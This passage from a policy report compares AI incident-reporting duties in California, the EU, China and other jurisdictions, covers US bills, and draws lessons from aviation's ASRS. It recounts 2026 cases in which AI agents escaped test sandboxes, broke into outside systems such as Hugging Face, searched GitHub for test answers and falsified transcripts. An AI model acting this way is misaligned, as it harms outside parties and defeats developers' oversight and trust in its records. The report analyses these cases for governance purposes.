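| Which events | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Serious incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
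| Recipient | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in an emergency | The European AI Office | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect confidential information | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Administrative fines |

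Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty.

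Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a reporting duty is enforceable only if it has a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Article 55 is incomplete by this test because "without undue delay" is not a fixed period. Schwab and colleagues also argue that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period. This seems too strict, since the Commission could reasonably call a three-month delay undue. But a company that waited three weeks could plausibly reply that it was still investigating, as OpenAI did in Australia.

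### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models supplies the missing deadlines for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 in some other way. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have five days to report it, even though California law might never require a report of the same theft.

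According to a 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the signatory must then send the authorities an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Its reports must cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the company's corrective actions and the root cause. This schedule suits incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, whose full extent took weeks to establish.

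Signatories must also look for incidents by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report problems. This is useful because the duty to report otherwise depends on what a company happens to notice. But OpenAI would not have learned from external sources about the Medicare intrusion, which only a search of its own records revealed.

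The code is weaker on near misses. It defines them, but Schwab and colleagues point out that the provider decides whether a near miss is worth mentioning. The provider has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe the event materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Even then, the AI Office is likely to hear of the event first through an update to the company's safety documents rather than an incident report.

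### The high-risk systems in Article 73

Under Article 73, a provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident is widespread or has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Schwab and colleagues count this duty as binding and in force.

The EU AI Act's incident-reporting requirement probably has little practical effect for now. In 2026 an EU law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, few companies will have had to set up the compliance systems that would help them notice and report an incident. The Omnibus also requires a defined group of providers to report directly to the AI Office instead of to national authorities, with the same deadlines.

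Article 55 is the more relevant of the two for the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026. Those agents ran on general-purpose models, and a developer's hacking test is not one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

### China's rules on unlawful content

China required some AI companies to report incidents before California or the EU did. The Future of Life Institute describes two sets of rules from 2023 that it says apply to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a provider must promptly remove or disable unlawful AI-generated content, retrain or adjust its model where necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers of services that create or alter media with AI to remove illegal or harmful content,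 keep records and make a "timely" report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and other departments.

These duties are broader than SB 53 in one respect, because a single piece of unlawful content can trigger them without any injury or damage. But their purpose is to control information, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they have no direct link to catastrophic risks. They do not clearly cover a model that breaks into a company's server without producing forbidden content, or Kimi K3's search for test answers on GitHub.

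Chinese companies may also have arrangements with the government that go beyond these rules. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute for a 2025 review that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and points of contact at government agencies for specific risks such as biological and cyber threats. In that review, the institute found no information about frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

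### Most other countries have no such duty

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, India, Japan and Brazil. By 30 July 2026, they had compiled 105 records on serious-incident reporting. For 78 of these, they had searched for a provision and confirmed that there was none. The other 27 were provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting.

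The records do not correspond to countries, so the figures do not mean that three-quarters of governments have no rule. But half of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no reporting duty at all.

Many of the provisions are weak. Of the 27, 19 state no consequence for a company or agency that fails to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report harm from generative AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU currently requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

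Several countries have added AI to reporting systems that they built for something else. South Korea's binding AI law has a computing threshold but no channel for reporting incidents. Under voluntary guidelines, financial companies there should tell their supervisor about AI incidents that could threaten the financial system. The advantage is that the regulator already knows the companies and has power over them. But even a serious AI incident may not trigger a report if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, because the older systems were designed around those events.

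Unusually, the Korean guidelines also call for a report when an incident may be about to occur. They are stricter on near misses than the EU's code, but compliance is voluntary. India has separated reporting from punishment. Its planned national database would accept reports of AI incidents without penalty, and a committee on AI in finance has recommended a tolerant approach to companies that report in good faith. Schwab and colleagues treat the absence of consequences as a flaw in most countries, but India's approach is deliberate and resembles the safe harbour that some economists and business scholars would favour.

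Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also found few working systems. They used public information to judge how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Even the stronger laws have no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues that found this gap in both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The break-ins that resulted from Irregular's faulty test environment were such incidents, and no provision in the twenty jurisdictions would have required anyone to combine them.

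### The proposals in Congress

US law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents to the federal government, although securities or cybersecurity rules may require companies to report some of the same events. Members of Congress have proposed several such duties since June 2026, with quite different deadlines. The table compares these proposals with the two state laws.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Recipient |
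|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models |
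| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not passed | 7 days | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised | 72 hours | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department |

The narrowest proposal, Congressman Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), deals only with reporting. The Commerce Department would designate the models it covers. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, developers of those models would have to report certain dangerous incidents within seven days of discovering them, and the department would then have to inform Congress of the most serious ones within 48 hours. SB 53 allows California's agencies to inform the legislature about a particular incident but does not require them to.

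The FRONTIER Act covers much more, including safety frameworks and outside auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before a House committee. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the July version used California's four categories but left out the condition of death or bodily injury. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or any loss of control, even if no one was killed or injured. This requirement might have covered the agents that escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, depending on how regulators interpreted "loss of control".

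The July version also had a stronger penalty: up to $1 million per violation for each day. A company that hid an incident for 30 days could have owed $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. But the bill would have overridden new state laws on incident reporting, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two proposals from the start of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a major change from the July bill. Hashim and colleagues consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal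 safety standards.

MONITOR would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. This would do little about incidents during testing, especially when the developer has no plans to release the model, as with the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. It would also make incident reporting mandatory, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement does not specify which incidents companies would have to report or how quickly. Those details will determine whether the duty covers more than California's.

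The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give companies a reason to prevent break-ins, but it could discourage them from disclosing those that nobody else had noticed, unless the bill also penalised them for not reporting. The sponsors promise civil penalties for violations but have not given amounts for late or missing reports.

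Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could order a dangerous model halted almost immediately. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce all of these proposals.

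## What have the mandatory rules produced so far?

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the EU's Article 55 for sixteen, but neither has yet produced much public information. One developer's incident report to the EU is publicly known, and apparently none to California. Officials in both places are looking into the 2026 intrusions, but they started only after the victim and the developers had disclosed them publicly. The best-documented case, the July intrusion at Hugging Face, helps explain why so little information has come through mandatory reporting.

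### Did the Hugging Face intrusion count?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written in late July within days of OpenAI's first statement, compared the intrusion with SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident. The analysis also applies to New York and Illinois, because both states define the term exactly as California does.

| Category | What happened | Reportable? |
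|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | Nobody died or suffered injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality | Limited financial harm, far from $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | The agents escaped, but nobody died or suffered injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Depends on how one reads three conditions | Unclear |

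Only the last category could apply, and all three of its conditions have to hold.

For this reporting requirement to apply, the agents must have used deception against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, since the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception grew stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

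The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company, so they consider this condition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The law's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading, because it excludes only tests meant to elicit the deception itself.

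A test that Anthropic ran in April is closer to what the exclusion describes. A researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, but according to KQED it then went further than the challenge required and reached the wider internet. Even when escape is part of a test, it can be hard to say which of the model's actions the test was designed to elicit.

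Finally, the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. An intrusion that injured nobody and cost little is also far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people.

A reasonable reply is that the condition concerns the risk an event reveals, so the damage it did does not settle the question. The law lists both autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as conduct that can lead to a catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the law sets no measure for "materially increased", so a company's lawyers could defend either answer.

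Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a report is supposed to give the state the facts, but a developer needs many of those facts to decide whether a report is due. The dates in this case support them. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. METR and Redwood published their finding about falsified transcripts 22 days after that deadline. OpenAI had the transcripts all along and could have checked them sooner, but a company that hadn't yet done so could honestly have concluded that it had nothing to report.

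### What California decided

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

That is sensible as a general rule, because an emergency office does not need a report each time a criminal steals a password from an AI company. But at Hugging Face the attackers were AI agents, which makes the case much more relevant to a law about dangerous models than an ordinary theft. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their detailed findings. Those findings were public by 9 September, when Mission Local printed the spokesperson's explanation, and the office was still defending the threshold.

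The same article reports that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the takeover of the German wiki either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September Wiener, who was then running for Congress, was saying that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody can test that claim because the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

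Even if the intrusion had met the definition, California might have learned little from a report, because the form is so short. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders needed to know in July, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. OpenAI answered both questions in its voluntary report of 26 August, though SB 53 would not have required it to.

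The state has since moved closer to its critics' position. In November it recommended expanding incident reporting, according to a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The release refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The state consulted Cal OES, among other bodies.

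### Has anyone filed a report?

No critical safety incident report to Cal OES appears to be publicly known. This is only weak evidence that the office has received none, because reports are exempt from the public-records law and companies don't have to announce the ones they file. State officials may also know about incidents that nobody formally reported to them. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face.

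The only known report in the EU is OpenAI's about the German wiki. The European Commission would not say when OpenAI filed it. A reporting duty is meant to inform the Commission of incidents the public doesn't know about, and this report did so only if OpenAI filed it before Reuters broke the story on 4 September. After that, the Commission could have read most of it in the news. It is also unclear whether OpenAI thought Article 55 obliged it to report.

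Employees are one possible check on companies that fail to file. SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities about an unreported critical safety incident, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, identifies two weaknesses. The protection excludes contractors and outside evaluators, so it would not have covered the METR and Redwood researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices. The state can also fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can sue for damages.

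The first real information may come from the annual summaries that Cal OES must send to the legislature and governor from 1 January 2027. They could show how many reports the office reviewed and, because the form has a question about it, how many involved internal use of a model. If the first summary counts incidents when the press knows of none that fits the definition, it would be the first public evidence that SB 53 had revealed hidden incidents.

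A count of zero would be much harder to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious enough happened, that companies read the fourth category narrowly, or that they failed to report incidents they should have. The summaries may also be vague because they need to keep companies anonymous. In January 2026, according to LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model large enough to make them frontier developers.

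Cal OES also has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after receiving an alarming report, as LawAI points out.

### Models below the threshold

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and many of the most capable models may not reach that threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. He made the point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), while discussing how laboratories might limit the pace of AI development.

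Anthropic as a company is probably still covered by the law, since one model above the threshold is enough and "most" suggests that it had at least one. But the duty to report depends on the model involved in the incident. If a Claude model below the threshold caused someone's death, Anthropic would not have to tell Cal OES.

The law counts operations used in fine-tuning as well as in the initial training, but this doesn't seem to bring any of these models back within its scope. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on X that Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages of training.

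In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov uses rough guesses to show how the gap could widen. He supposes that training Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since make training about three times as efficient. An equally capable model would now need 10^26, which is California's threshold. Another improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3.3 × 10^25, below California's threshold but still above the EU's 10^25. These figures are one commenter's estimates, but any fixed threshold will cover fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

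Outsiders can't easily check which models the law covers because developers rarely publish their training compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Three Claude models were involved in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Some or all of them may have been below the law's threshold, and Anthropic would have had no duty to report incidents involving those models to California, even if somebody had died.

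Replacing compute with a better measure would not be simple. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Pretraining loss would indicate capability more directly than the number of operations does, but it leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, including much of their ability in coding and science.

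Legislators had doubts about the law's coverage before Kaplan's article. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. She added, according to Mission Local, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was not accusing a particular company, but if the chair of the committee responsible for the subject could not tell whether companies were obeying the law, the public had little chance of finding out.

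### Investigations in California and the EU

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Mission Local. Bonta can seek penalties under SB 53, but a case against OpenAI for failing to report would be difficult after Cal OES decided that the company had nothing to report. He would probably need to rely on a different duty in SB 53 or on another law.

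The European Commission has gone further, in several steps:

- On 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers, officials said the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions, as Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- By early September it had made its first reported use of those powers. It asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).
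- On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed at a summit in Dublin that its AI Office had sent requests for information.
- On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January.

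The Commission confirmed less than Bloomberg reported. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still "assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

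As far as the public record shows, all of these inquiries followed voluntary disclosures rather than mandatory reports. The first official step came on 31 July, the day after Anthropic's disclosure. Confidential reports might have contributed, but nobody has said so.

So far, legal powers have been more useful for questioning companies about known incidents than for discovering unknown ones. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the requests after judging the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient. OpenAI could refuse to answer similar questions from members of Congress, but refusing the Commission is riskier because the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover.

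### Does the AI Act cover tests?

The EU's investigations may fail because the AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not put on the market or into service. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, explains that real-world testing falls outside this exemption, but that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

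The companies have a good argument because the intrusions happened during tests, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the one at Hugging Face. Legal experts made this argument in October, according to Stanciuc. Bloomberg's sources took the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The facts of each case may matter more than the general principle. OpenAI's agents included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model, and the company had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If customers in the EU could already use it, the exemption may not cover OpenAI's tests of it in July. Anthropic's models had internet access from the start of their tests because of a misunderstanding with its contractor. The Commission could argue that this was real-world testing, even if unintended, and Anthropic could reply that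 real-world testing has to be deliberate.

The outcome will affect more than these two companies, because most of the known intrusions of 2026 happened during testing or training. If the exemption covers them, developers will have no duty under Article 55 to report similar incidents, however much damage an unreleased model does. California's law covers models that are still in development, but in most cases it requires severe harm, which is a higher threshold than the EU's.

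### A complaint about risk assessments

In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The complaint concerns risk assessments rather than incidents. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in May to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

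Whether or not the Midas Project is right, it was able to make its case by comparing OpenAI's published promises with its published system cards. Incident reports are confidential, so it could not have made a similar comparison with them.

### The case for patience

Both laws are new. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened in SB 53's seventh month in force and three weeks before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. Regulators often take years to finish a first major case, so the absence of fines in December 2026 is not evidence that the laws have failed.

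SB 53's supporters can also argue that it worked as intended, since legislators wrote it for catastrophes and none occurred. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a way out of a dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence for better laws later. AEI similarly regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

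This is a good argument for starting with a modest law but a weaker one for the reporting threshold, because a law meant to generate evidence should have captured the most informative incident of its first year. The Carnegie report says California should ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of its writers now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, so future decisions about reporting may draw on the report's advice.

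The laws may also have changed companies' behavior in ways outsiders cannot see. SB 53 requires large developers to let certain staff report catastrophic risks anonymously through an internal channel, and to update the board on those reports every quarter, as LawAI explains. It also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. That could make some voluntary disclosures more trustworthy, since a company that plays down such a risk may be breaking the law. OpenAI's May 2026 framework, which is at issue in the Midas complaint, is a visible product of SB 53.

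The laws may also have prompted disclosures merely by existing. A company's lawyers might be unsure whether an incident fits the fourth category and decide that publishing it is safer than having to defend their silence later. The evidence for this is thin. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing accounts of their failures in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, though those failures were much less serious. Google kept quiet about its models' intrusions for about two months while SB 53 was in force. Bonta and the Commission can find out how much the laws mattered more easily than outsiders can, because they can ask OpenAI when its lawyers first considered a report and why they decided for or against one.

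## What has incident reporting achieved in aviation?

AI incident reporting laws are too new to have much of a record, but US aviation has collected voluntary incident reports for 50 years. The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974. A controller cleared TWA Flight 514 to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, without stating a minimum altitude. The crew thought they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, but that minimum applied only closer to the airport. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

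A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that they narrowly missed the mountain at night and discovered their error after landing. United had recently set up an internal programme that promised pilots anonymity and no punishment, and the crew used it to report the incident. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and asked several of its own pilots to read the approach chart. They all read it correctly, so United made no recommendation to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It sent a notice to its own crews but had no way to warn crews at other airlines.

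The FAA had known about the hazard for years before Flight 514 crashed, according to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes. In July 1970, TWA wrote to the FAA that pilots and controllers needed to agree on what such a clearance allowed, and that the situation was potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study and cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December, but cancelled the notice the following June. The lesson usually drawn from the crash is that airlines should share warnings. Sharing United's report might have saved Flight 514, but the FAA might also have prevented the crash by acting on TWA's letter.

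Witnesses told the NTSB that people didn't report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and asked for a system that gave immunity to people who reported. The FAA started one in spring 1975. It soon recognised that few pilots would admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which does aviation research but doesn't regulate anyone, to run the system. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

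### How an ASRS report becomes a warning

Anyone may report a mistake, a hazard or a near miss to ASRS. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Pilots sent 69% of them, flight attendants 15% and air traffic controllers 3%.

Each Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It also deletes everything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report. Collecting contact details first lets the analysts ask why something went wrong, which they couldn't do if reports were anonymous from the start.

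The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA does not let them have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for people who report to NASA. First, NASA will not give their reports to the FAA, and the FAA may not use those reports to punish anyone. Second, reporters can avoid a penalty when the FAA learns of a violation from somebody else. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine them or suspend their licences if they can prove that they reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

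Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude on 1 May and reports it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 8 May. If a controller also reports the pilot, the FAA may open a case. The pilot can then show the stamped strip that ASRS returned as proof of the report, and keep flying.

The waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and events that show a lack of competence, and it is not available to anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes are also not confidential, because NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names included. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme. According to the FAA's 2021 guidance, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

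When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, ASRS alerts the organisation responsible, though it can't order a correction. It sends alert bulletins for urgent cases and "For Your Information" notices for the rest, and its staff discuss the most important ones with the FAA every month. In 2023, for example, ASRS sent a notice that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction.

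### What the reports have changed

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month when it began and now usually receives more than 10,000. It has received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimated that ASRS receives 126,000 reports a year and that airlines forward 85% of them from their own internal programmes. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

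ASRS has sent over 8,150 alerts since it began, about one for every 280 reports. Recipients seem to have taken the early ones seriously. According to Billings, one of the system's founders, ASRS sent 130 alerts in its first quarter and received answers to 108, and recipients were acting on 70 of those.

NASA also credits ASRS with a part in larger changes. One is crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and question each other's decisions. Another is the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical stages of a flight. NASA says the automatic system that warns pilots of an impending collision also has its origins in ASRS. More recently, reports helped persuade the industry to rename the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", which makes it clearer that this pilot has a job to do.

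NASA is assessing its own programme here, and claims only to have contributed to these changes. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but better engines, navigation equipment and simulators helped too. The evidence that ASRS gets particular hazards fixed is therefore much stronger than any estimate of the lives it has saved.

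### Why the reports don't give a rate

A rise in ASRS reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous, that pilots have become more willing to report, or that another airline has started forwarding its files. NASA doesn't check whether reports are true, and fewer than 20% of them enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. In its notes for database users, the FAA advises against inferring trends from the data, because many people who could report an event never do. It recommends using the reports to find hazards that deserve further study.

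A smaller programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation had the same difficulty in 2025. Its monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, while regulatory violations fell from six to none. Both declines could reflect an improvement, but the foundation cautioned that employees might simply have been reporting less, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service.

NASA once surveyed pilots to measure how often safety incidents happened to them. A National Academies review found that a few pilots had a large effect on the totals. For example, 20 pilots accounted for 497 of the 928 reported landings on a runway that another aircraft was occupying or crossing. Many respondents also gave round numbers, which suggested that they were guessing. The review concluded that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

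Better figures exist for some kinds of event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems, where at least ten other sources supplement the main source of reports. The FAA also counts runway incursions, in which a plane, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, but the total can hide a rise in serious cases. In 2025 the total fell slightly while the most serious cases rose by 44%, according to Ryan (2026), in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*.

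### Thousands of warnings before a collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. From October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes had over 15,000 close encounters at the airport, 85 of them extremely close, according to FLYING magazine.

NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA had safety data showing such encounters but did not analyse them adequately or act in time. According to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, officials mostly reviewed the events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and the board heard that "the pattern was missed." The board also heard that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged them from filing reports because reports made their facility look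 bad.

After an earlier near miss in which a plane came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Fifty years after Flight 514, the FAA had again failed to act on a warning. A reporting system for AI could fail in the same way if its staff judged each escaped agent separately without looking for what the cases had in common.

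### The reports that aviation law requires

ASRS supplements mandatory reporting. Under US rules in 49 CFR Part 830, aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident, which broadly means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The duty also covers some serious incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. After an accident, the operator has 10 days to file a written report.

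The EU combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff have 72 hours to report any event on a list of significant safety risks set out in law. They usually report to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. Staff can report anything else through a voluntary channel. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must normally send the authorities a preliminary analysis within 30 days and a final one within three months.

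The regulation gives people similar protection whether they had to report or chose to. Subject to national criminal law, governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from a report. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Aviation professionals call this a "just culture". The regulation shows that lawmakers can compel people to report and also protect them when they do.

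### Developers are more like Boeing than like pilots

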